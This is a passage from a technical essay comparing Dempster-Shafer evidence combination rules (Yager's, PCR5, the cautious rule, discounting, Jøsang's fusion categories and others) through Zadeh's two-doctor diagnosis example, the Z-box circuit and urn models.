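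Under Yager's rule, the order of combination determines whether the result is a fairly confident diagnosis of meningitis (C) or no specific support for it. After the first two reports are combined, 0.8 of the mass is on Θ, and the third doctor's 0.8 on meningitis moves most of that to C. If the first doctor's report is combined last, every product in that step includes mass from A or {A, B}, so none of it can go to C.

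The effect does not weaken with more doctors. If we start with the first doctor's report and add ten reports like the second doctor's one by one, PCR5 gives meningitis about 0.99. If we start with those ten and add the first doctor's last, it gives 0.65. In effect the last report has the most influence, which may suit a sensor tracking a changing scene but makes no sense for doctors' opinions about one patient.

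Users can avoid this by combining all the reports at once. Yager's rule then needs only a running record of the masses before any conflict moves to Θ. For the three doctors, it gives 0.024 to A, 0.016 to {A, B} and 0.96 to Θ, which differs from both of the other answers. Tchamova and Dezert call PCR5 "quasi-associative" in a similar sense. But PCR5 traces each piece of conflict back to the sets that produced it, so its record must hold more than the total conflict and grows quickly with the number of reports.

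The disjunctive rule gives the same result in any order, but combining two doctors who agree produces less confidence than either had alone. If each has a belief of 0.6 in a tumour, the combined belief is 0.36, the chance that both reports support a tumour. Averaging leaves belief at 0.6, so agreement adds no confidence, which is the weakness that Christensen's drug-dose example exposed.

Under some of these rules, a vacuous report, from a doctor who knows nothing, also changes the result. Averaging it with the first doctor's report halves the mass on a tumour to 0.3. Under the disjunctive rule, one vacuous report makes the whole result vacuous. PCR1 ignores a vacuous report when combining it with one other report, but not with two. Smarandache and Dezert call this flaw in their own rule a "severe drawback". In their example, two reports give the first of two possible answers 0.570, and adding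 a vacuous third report lowers this to 0.507. If a third doctor who had never seen the patient joined the two here, PCR1 would lower meningitis from 0.32 to 0.21. Smarandache and Dezert introduced later PCR rules to remove the problem, and PCR5 ignores a vacuous report.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) helps interpret such comparisons by matching each rule to a situation in which it would be correct. For Dempster's rule, that situation is the repeated random draw that explained why the second doctor had no effect, where contradictory rounds do not count. With the two doctors, it takes five draws on average to get a round that counts, and with total conflict the drawing never ends.

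The disjunctive and Dubois–Prade rules fit this approach because they are based on explicit assumptions about when the sources are right. Averaging would be correct if exactly one of the doctors deserved belief and a fair coin had decided which. PCR5 is harder to fit in, because it is justified by a principle that conflict should be returned to the sets involved, and nobody seems to have described doctors for whom its 0.488 would be the true chance of meningitis.

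### When the evidence overlaps

The *cautious rule*, which Denœux introduced in 2007, is often listed as an alternative to Dempster's rule, but it solves the different problem of combining evidence that is not distinct. Dempster's rule requires distinct evidence. If two doctors read the same scan and each assign a belief of 0.6 to a tumour, Dempster's rule counts the scan twice and gives 0.84, but the right answer is 0.6.

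Denœux's cautious rule first breaks each report into simple pieces. Each piece supports a single set and leaves the rest of its mass, w, on the whole frame, so a small w means strong evidence for the set. When Dempster's rule combines two pieces that support the same set, it multiplies their weights, so two weights of 0.4 become 0.16 and belief rises from 0.6 to 0.84. The cautious rule takes the smaller of the two weights, so 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.4, and belief stays at 0.6. Combining a report with itself therefore changes nothing, and the order of the reports does not matter.

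The decomposition also produces pieces with w above 1, which stand for reasons *not* to believe something. These cause a problem when a report is combined with a vacuous one. One of Denœux's examples puts 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.2 on the whole frame, and its decomposition includes a weight of 7/4 for b. A vacuous report has weight 1 everywhere, and the rule keeps the smaller weight, so the reason against b disappears. The combined report puts 0.43 on b alone, while the original put nothing there. Denœux replies that most reports used in practice have no weights above 1, and for those a vacuous report is harmless.

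The first doctor's report has no such decomposition because it assigns no mass to Θ, so the formula for the weights would divide by zero. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) notes that the same restriction keeps the cautious rule from applying directly to ordinary probability distributions.

One can get round this by moving a tiny share of the first doctor's mass to Θ and letting the share shrink. The result approaches 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}, which is again the first doctor's report. With a share of 1 per cent, the cautious rule gives meningitis 0.074, compared with 0.038 under Dempster's rule. The cautious rule gives the same 0.074 whether one colleague suspects meningitis or a hundred give the identical report, which is correct if all hundred looked at the same scan. It therefore doesn't help with the two doctors, whose evidence is assumed to be separate.

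### Haenni's case against replacing the rule

Lefevre and his colleagues first published their general formula in *Information Fusion* in 2002. Rolf Haenni, who later answered Zadeh's example by discounting, replied in the same journal with a short comment, *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?* (Haenni 2002). He objected that the weighted rules lose associativity, which allows reports to be grouped in any way. He also thought that a user who gets an odd result should re-examine the model. In an earlier mailing-list discussion, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, he wrote that he had always been able to find the source of a "counter-intuitive" example within minutes, and that it was usually "an incomplete model hiding some implicitly given knowledge".

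In the two-doctor example, the hidden knowledge would be that doctors make mistakes. Denœux reports the same argument sympathetically, but adds that many researchers working on real applications want a larger choice of rules.

Lefevre and colleagues concede the loss of associativity. Their main answer is that discounting needs extra information too, because somebody has to choose the rates. Their own weights also have to be chosen, but there is one for each set, whereas discounting has one rate for each source. They show that any choice of discount rates corresponds to some choice of weights, and report that adjusting the weights directly gave significantly better classification in a pattern-recognition problem. Some of that gain is to be expected, because the weights can fit the data more closely. A frame with three answers has eight weights, counting one for the empty set, while two sources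 have only two discount rates.

In the two-doctor example, the combined masses before normalisation are a fifth of the first doctor's, so PCR1 gives a mixture of 60 per cent of the first doctor's report and 40 per cent of the second's. Discounting the first doctor by 2/17, or about 12 per cent, and then applying Dempster's rule gives exactly the same mixture. This counts against PCR1, because its user discounts the first doctor without choosing to.

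Worse, the implied doubt depends on what the *second* doctor reports:

| Second doctor's mass on meningitis | Doubt about the first doctor that would give the PCR1 result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.3% |
| 0.8 | 11.8% |
| 0.98 | 1.9% |

If users judge reliability before seeing the reports, as Shafer requires, there is no reason for the rate to rise and then fall. Haenni's approach of stating the doubt openly seems better here, though the critics are still right that somebody has to supply the number.

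A deeper disagreement is about what masses are. Haenni's framework starts from assumptions with probabilities, such as "this witness is reliable", and works out which answers each combination of assumptions would establish. Normalisation then has the same justification as in the story of the coded messages. Lefevre and colleagues follow Smets, who does not base masses on such probabilities. They accept that normalisation is justified in Haenni's framework but deny that this justification applies to theirs. They compare the two theories to water and electricity, which are different things even though their flows obey the same equations.

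This weakens the case for normalising, but it isn't a reason to give the conflict to C. Pichon and Denœux observe that the unnormalised rule has formal justifications of its own, which the many other proposed rules lack. On Smets's view of belief, the better-supported alternative to Dempster's rule is therefore the unnormalised rule, which leaves 0.8 on the empty set and also assigns nothing to meningitis.

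### The 2024 repair

Aragão and Alcântara divide earlier repairs into those that redistribute the conflict, as most of the rules above do, and those that correct the reports before applying Dempster's rule. A simple version of the second type replaces both reports with their average and combines the average with itself. For the two doctors, this assigns 0.482 to A, 0.156 to {A, B}, 0.357 to C and 0.004 to Θ.

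*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) proposes a recent method of this kind, which combines a measure of conflict with weights based on past experience. With only two doctors, a symmetric measure of conflict cannot show which one is out of line, so any difference in their weights would have to come from their past records.

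Aragão and Alcântara claim that all the earlier rules fail to solve the Dempster paradox because they are algebraic, and that a method based on probabilistic logic is needed. The claim is wrong by their own definition of the anomaly, because none of the alternative rules in the table returns either report with the standard numbers.

Their method has two steps. The first converts each report into weights on single answers, by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members:

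$$\mu(x)=\sum_{H\ni x}\frac{m(H)}{|H|}$$

This is Smets's pignistic probability under another name. The second step combines the converted reports with Dempster's formula, using μ in place of m, and then rescales the result.

The first doctor's 0.4 on {A, B} splits equally between A and B, giving weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for the three diseases. The second doctor's weights are 0.083, 0.083 and 0.833. Multiplying the two sets disease by disease gives 0.067, 0.017 and 0, and rescaling returns the first doctor's converted weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The second doctor's weights on A and B are equal whatever the values of b1 and b2, so that report still has no effect.

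The output differs from the first doctor's original report, which had 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}, but the difference comes entirely from the conversion. Replacing the second doctor with someone who knows nothing would also give 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The difference is therefore not proof that the method has solved the problem, although Aragão and Alcântara take it as such.

This may not be the intended calculation, because Aragão and Alcântara define μ only for single answers but apply it to sets such as {A, C} in their combination formula and worked example. One way to extend μ is to let μ(S) be the sum of m(H)/|H| over every set H that contains all of S. This gives 0.692 to A, 0.231 to B and 0.077 to {A, B}. These figures again do not depend on b1 or b2, and a vacuous second report gives the same figures. Neither reading gives {A, B} the mass of 1 − a that the paper lists among its results. Meningitis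 has zero mass on both readings. Aragão and Alcântara say that this zero does not neglect the second doctor's opinion, but the only reason they offer is that the other masses change.

They also state a theorem that the combined result always differs from both reports whenever the reports differ from each other. A small change to the example refutes it. Suppose the first doctor puts 0.6 on a tumour and 0.4 on a concussion. The conversion has no mass on the pair to divide, so it leaves this report unchanged. Combining it with the second doctor's report gives 0.6 and 0.4 on either reading, which is the first doctor's report. The proof fails because it divides by the first report's mass on every set, and some of those masses can be zero.

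## Can an experiment show which rule is right?

With the standard numbers, the rules compared so far give meningitis values from 0 to 0.49, and arguments from principle have not settled which rule to use. In 2015 Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the question with an electronic circuit, the Z-box. They designed it to merge the two reports in Zadeh's example by itself, and compared its output with the result of Dempster's rule.

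### The Z-box

The Z-box has a 6-volt battery and three white LEDs, one each for meningitis, concussion and a tumour. Two sub-circuits feed the LEDs, each with its own switches and adjustable resistors. The question for both sources is which LED shines brightest.

Each sub-circuit represents one of Zadeh's doctors. When only the first is on, 32.5 milliamperes (mA) flow through the meningitis lamp, none through the concussion lamp and 3.6 mA through the tumour lamp. These currents are 0.9, 0 and 0.1 of the total, matching the masses in one doctor's report. The other sub-circuit swaps the currents for meningitis and concussion. The last step is to switch on both sub-circuits.

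| | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-circuit alone | 32.5 mA | 0 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Second sub-circuit alone | 0 mA | 32.5 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Both together | 32.5 mA | 32.5 mA | 6.9 mA |
| Shares with both together | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PCR6 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.028 |

PCR6 is related to PCR5 and gives the same result for two sources. Dezert and colleagues write that their findings "clearly invalidate" the output of Dempster's rule, and that nature does not combine evidence the way the rule does. They also mention a water-tank version, the "Z-aquarium", which they left out because it is harder to set up.

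The paper's title refers to a real experiment, but the combined currents came from circuit-simulation software. This hardly matters, because the circuit is so simple that nobody doubts roughly what real lamps would do. It matters more that the test used Zadeh's numbers. The paper also describes the two-doctor example, but the Z-box could not have reproduced it because it has no lamp for "tumour or concussion".

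### What the circuit computes

Currents that meet in the same lamp add, so the box adds the two reports lamp by lamp, apart from a small loss at the tumour lamp, which gets 6.9 mA instead of 7.2. Both sub-circuits deliver the same total current, so dividing by the new total gives the average of the two reports. The circuit would average any other pair of reports on single diseases too. Dezert and colleagues point out that the result matches averaging and call it "relatively" consistent with PCR6. But PCR6 gives the tumour less than a third of the share that the circuit does, so if read strictly, the test would count against PCR6 as well.

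The currents also represent beliefs poorly. With 32.5 mA in one lamp and 3.6 mA in another, there is no doubt which lamp is brighter, so a source based on the currents would put all its mass on one lamp, not 0.9. Switching on the second sub-circuit also changes the state of the lamps, whereas a second medical opinion adds information about a patient without changing the disease.

An experiment with a different device would have supported Dempster's rule. Suppose white light with equal parts of red, green and blue passes through two coloured filters, one behind the other. One filter lets through 90 per cent of the red, none of the green and 10 per cent of the blue. The other lets through none of the red, 90 per cent of the green and 10 per cent of the blue. Only blue gets past both, at 1 per cent of its original strength, so all the light that emerges is blue, which corresponds to the tumour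 in Zadeh's example.

The filters can also represent the two doctors, if each filter passes the three colours in proportion to one doctor's plausibilities for the three diseases. The first filter passes all the red, 40 per cent of the green and no blue. The second passes 20 per cent of the red, 20 per cent of the green and 90 per cent of the blue. Behind the first filter, the light is 71.4 per cent red and 28.6 per cent green. Adding the second filter cuts the brightness to a fifth but does not change the colour.

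Filters multiply and parallel currents add, but neither fact shows which operation suits a diagnosis, so the filters give no reason to ignore the second doctor. Dezert and colleagues say they do not want to discuss what masses mean, and they reasonably complain that the rule's defenders have never produced an undisputed experimental test of it. But choosing a circuit that adds currents already settles what the masses mean in the circuit experiment.

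### Counting balls in an urn

An older criticism concerns whether the results of Dempster's rule match frequencies. Lemmer (2013), in *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, which dates from 1985, imagines an urn of balls, each with a true but hidden label of a, b or c. Balls labelled a are light and red, those labelled b are heavy and red, and those labelled c are heavy and blue. A weight sensor can tell a from "b or c", and a colour sensor can tell "a or b" from c. Neither sensor makes mistakes.

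Suppose the urn holds 500 balls of type a, 300 of type b and 200 of type c. When every ball is measured, the weight sensor gives a with frequency 0.5 and {b, c} with frequency 0.5, while the colour sensor gives {a, b} with frequency 0.8 and c with frequency 0.2. Lemmer's test treats these frequencies as masses and combines them by Dempster's rule.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of the urn | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
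| Dempster's rule | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |

All the combined mass falls on single types, so belief and plausibility coincide and the theory gives one figure for each type. All three figures are wrong. In general, if p(a) and p(c) are the true shares, the rule gives type a

$$p(a)\times\frac{1-p(c)}{1-p(a)\,p(c)},$$

which is too low whenever the urn contains any balls of type c and a second type.

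The rule assumes that the sensors are independent, which implies that a tenth of all draws would produce a ball that is both light and blue (the conflict K = 0.1), but the urn contains no such ball. Accurate sensors never contradict each other, so Lemmer concludes that they cannot be independent except in trivial cases. Two accurate sensors run over the same patients could therefore never produce the two doctors' K of 0.8.

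Like Brodzik and Enders's population shares, the sensors' totals both describe the same urn, so they are not separate clues about one ball. But if somebody draws a ball and the sensors read "heavy" and "red", Dempster's rule intersects {b, c} with {a, b} and correctly gives b.

Lemmer's claim about independence is also a little too strong. If one sensor reads the suit of a playing card and another reads its rank, both are accurate and informative, and their readings are independent over a full pack. Dempster's rule combines the frequencies of suits and ranks to give each card its correct frequency of 1/52. The rule can therefore work on frequencies when the sources measure different features and can never conflict. Lemmer does show that it fails in many ordinary cases, including some of the applications that engineers were proposing at the time.

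### Estimating a chance

Wang's argument in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* is about evidence that keeps arriving. He takes a question with two answers, H and not-H, and a long run of independent outcomes, each of which supports one answer or the other. He finds four assertions in Shafer's book:

1. The chance of H is the long-run proportion of outcomes that support it.
2. With unlimited evidence, the degree of belief in H equals that chance.
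3. When separate pieces of evidence come together, their weights add.
4. Dempster's rule is the correct way to combine them.

Suppose each outcome supports its answer to degree 0.5 and assigns the other 0.5 to the whole frame. After 51 outcomes for H and 49 against, Dempster's rule gives H a belief of 0.8. After 510 for and 490 against, the belief is above 0.99999, although the proportion of outcomes for H is still 0.51. Wang proves that if this proportion converges, belief generally goes to 0, 0.5 or 1, so the four assertions cannot all be true.

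*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects Dempster's rule altogether. It makes a similar complaint about a coin, for which the rule gives a much stronger bias than either of two sources reported. If both sources give heads 0.6, for instance, the rule gives 0.69.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what kind of hypothesis H is. If H is "the next toss will be heads", 510 heads in 1,000 tosses should lead to a belief of about 0.51, and the rule is badly wrong. If H is a fixed fact, such as the patient's disease, near-certainty is correct, for the same reason as with the repeated snow readings. Wang's second assertion does not distinguish these two cases, and it is the easiest of the four for a defender to give up. Wang agrees that giving it up is more plausible than giving up the first or the third, but objects that the theory would then no longer generalise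 probability, which was its original aim.

A defender could also put the possible chances into the frame, so that "the chance of heads is 0.51" is one of the answers. Wang dislikes this option because somebody has to list a finite set of possible chances in advance.

Wang's own proposal represents evidence by the range that the proportion of successes could take after one more outcome. Six successes in ten give the interval from 6/11 to 7/11, and 600 in 1,000 give the much narrower one from 600/1001 to 601/1001. His rule combines two bodies of evidence by adding their counts. With two possible answers and a finite amount of evidence, one can translate these intervals into beliefs and plausibilities so that Wang's rule becomes exactly Dempster's rule. The two approaches differ in what the numbers mean and in what happens when the evidence is unlimited.

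That last case includes the first doctor, whose report gives meningitis a belief and a plausibility of exactly zero. In Wang's system, an interval of zero width stands for unlimited evidence, and no finite evidence can change it. The second doctor's interval for meningitis has some width, so Wang's rule also returns zero, overruling the second doctor as Dempster's rule does. Wang proposed this replacement for Dempster's rule eighteen years before he helped to publish the two-doctor example.

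### A process that the rule does describe

Lemmer also reverses his urn procedure, starting with blank balls. One sensor labels them at random in proportion to the first report's masses, and the other independently does the same with the second report's masses. He discards any ball whose two labels have no answer in common, then gives each remaining ball a true answer chosen from those its labels share. In this urn, belief and plausibility give correct limits for the proportion of balls with each answer.

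For the two doctors, this is the procedure of 1,000 random draws that explained why the second report drops out, with the added condition that nobody decides a ball's disease until both labels are on it. A patient, however, has the disease before any doctor arrives. Lemmer argues that people who have accurately observed a population cannot use Dempster's rule, so those who use it must have formed their beliefs without studying the population. He leaves open whether another model might avoid this problem. Shafer's coded messages are a candidate, since there the answer exists from the start and only the choice of code is random.

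Kłopotek and Matuszewski (2017), in *Evidence Against Evidence Theory (?!)*, written in about 1994, look for a reading in which the rule matches frequencies and the objects exist beforehand. They first show how simpler readings fail. In a small database, an observable attribute narrows a hidden one down to a set of values. One case has the true value d3 and the label {d2, d3}. If we condition on "d1 or d2", Dempster's rule keeps this case and relabels it {d2}, which is false because the true value is d3. A count of the second doctor's patients would have the same fault, because anyone with meningitis whom that doctor had marked Θ would stay in the count as "tumour or concussion".

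They give up the idea that combination uncovers true values. Instead, they let each object in a population pass several tests at once, so mass on {tumour, concussion} is the share of patients who test positive for both and negative for meningitis. The second report becomes a random *labelling process*. For each patient, somebody draws a set from the second report, discards the patient if none of the positive tests is in that set, and otherwise ignores any test outside it. They prove that the expected result is exactly what Dempster's rule gives.

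The arithmetic for the two doctors is the same as for the random draws, but the second doctor now contributes no observation of the patients. Kłopotek and Matuszewski acknowledge that the second report imposes a prejudice on the data, and compare it to a physician who stops ordering tests after finding one plausible explanation. This is a correct model of the formula, but it makes the formula look like an unattractive way to diagnose a patient.

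*Dempster's Rule as Seen by Little Colored Balls* (Jøsang and Pope, 2012) also uses coloured balls to examine the rule. Jøsang later cited the article for the view that Dempster's rule combines constraints. A constraint limits the possible outcomes, and two constraints together allow only outcomes that both allow.

### Choosing a rule by the situation

Averaging describes parallel currents, pooling counts describes repeated tosses of a coin, and Dempster's rule describes random labels with discards. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, therefore argues that one should classify the situation before choosing a rule. For example, the strength of a steel chain depends on its weakest link, while the speed of a relay swimming team depends on the average of its members. Testing the weakest-link formula on swimmers would not show whether it is right for chains.

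Jøsang, who works at the University of Oslo, turns this into a series of questions. An analyst goes through them in order and stops at the first answer that selects a rule:

| Question | Answer | Rule | Jøsang's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should totally conflicting reports have a combined result? | No | Constraint fusion (Dempster's rule) | Friends choosing a film |
| Should two identical reports combine to the same report? | No | Cumulative fusion | Fingerprint, voice and face sensors checking an identity |
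| Should a vacuous report affect the result? | Yes | Averaging fusion | A jury that has heard the same evidence |
| What should happen to conflicting mass? | Average it | Weighted fusion | Doctors who name single diseases |
| What should happen to conflicting mass? | Move it to larger sets | Weighted fusion with "vagueness maximisation" | Doctors who may name sets of diseases |

Jøsang's film example uses Zadeh's numbers. Alice gives one film 0.99, Bob gives another 0.99, and both give 0.01 to a third. Dempster's rule chooses the third film, which is sensible because it is the only one neither refuses to see. If each leaves 0.01 undecided, the third film falls from 1 to 0.015 and the two favourites get 0.49 each. For Zadeh's doctors, he recommends the last rule in the table, which gives 0.99 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.01 to a tumour.

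Such a scheme still returns only the first doctor's report in every category. With the standard numbers, Jøsang's formulas for cumulative, averaging and weighted fusion all give 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B}. The vagueness step does not change this result when the three diseases have equal starting probabilities.

The reason is the same as in Wang's system. Jøsang translates each report into a number of observations, and the less mass a report leaves on Θ, the more observations it stands for. The second doctor's 0.1 on Θ corresponds to 18 observations, 16 of meningitis and 2 of "tumour or concussion". The first doctor leaves nothing on Θ, which corresponds to infinitely many. Adding 18 to infinity changes nothing, and an average that weights reports by their evidence changes nothing either. (Plain averaging of the masses, by contrast, gives every report the same weight.)

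If the first doctor had left 0.01 on Θ, the report would count as 198 observations. Cumulative and averaging fusion would then give meningitis 0.073, and weighted fusion 0.067, compared with 0.038 under Dempster's rule. The difference grows with more doctors like the second. With ten of them, cumulative fusion gives meningitis 0.42, because it weighs 160 observations of meningitis against the first doctor's 198. Dempster's rule gives it more than 0.999. Counting observations can therefore give far more cautious results than Dempster's rule, and somebody who thinks that Dempster's rule produces too much certainty from too little evidence may prefer it.

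El-Mahassni (2019), in *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination*, offers a shorter list of questions for analysts who merge the outputs of sensors that detect cyber attacks:

1. Could the true answer be missing from the frame? If so, use Smets's unnormalised rule.
2. If not, is at least one sensor unreliable? If so, give each product of masses to the union of the two sets, as the disjunctive rule does.
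3. If not, do parts of the two reports conflict? If so, use Yager's rule. If there is no conflict, use Dempster's rule.

El-Mahassni, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, illustrates the protocol with two sensors and three kinds of attack. The conflict between the sensors is 0.17. After conversion to pignistic probabilities, the second attack is most likely under Dempster's and Smets's rules, by 0.43 to 0.42. The first is most likely under the disjunctive rule, by 0.38 to 0.37, and Yager's rule gives a tie. The example shows that the choice of rule can change the decision, but not which rule is better, because it has no true answer to compare the results with.

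The protocol keeps Dempster's rule only where there is no conflict to normalise, and there it gives the same result as Smets's and Yager's rules. This restriction seems hard to justify, because an analyst who reaches the third question has already said that the frame is complete and every sensor is reliable, and under those assumptions an impossible pair of meanings should be ruled out. If the conflict makes the analyst doubt the sensors, it is better to go back and change the answer to the second question. Jøsang's questions make more sense here, because they reserve Dempster's rule for cases where every source has to be right or every party has to agree.

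### The two doctors under each reading

The right rule for the two doctors depends on what kind of statement they are making. If their reports are joint constraints, Dempster's rule applies and gives meningitis 0. If the reports are testimony from separate witnesses, each unreliable 10 per cent of the time, discounting gives meningitis the 0.205 calculated earlier. If they are opinions to average, meningitis gets 0.4.

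Read as constraints, the reports could describe two friends choosing among films A, B and C. The first refuses to see C and leans towards A. The second would much rather see C but would accept A or B equally. If they want to go together, they cannot see C, and the first friend's preference decides in favour of A. A hundred more friends who prefer C would not change this as long as the first one has to come. Similarly, if one doctor knows that the patient is allergic to a drug, it does not matter how many colleagues recommend it. But doctors cannot veto a disease, so the constraint reading fits a diagnosis only if the first doctor's evidence really excludes meningitis.

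Treating the doctors as fallible witnesses fits the example better, because the sources are assumed to be independent. Averaging would suit two doctors who had read the same scan.

Kłopotek and Matuszewski suggest explaining masses to 1,000 people who have never heard of the theory, giving them the opinions of two independent experts, and asking what they now believe. They knew of no such study when they wrote. The experiment would test whether Dempster's rule describes how people reason, but people reason badly about probability in many well-known ways, so a match would not show that the rule is right.

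A hospital could learn more from its own records by finding the patients about whom the first doctor had made this kind of report and comparing the reports with the diagnoses that later tests confirmed. A single case of meningitis would show that the doctor's zero was wrong, but the records could never prove it right. Even if none of 300 such patients had meningitis, the data would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In the earlier calculation, a 1 per cent chance that the first doctor was unreliable was enough for four colleagues to reverse the diagnosis.
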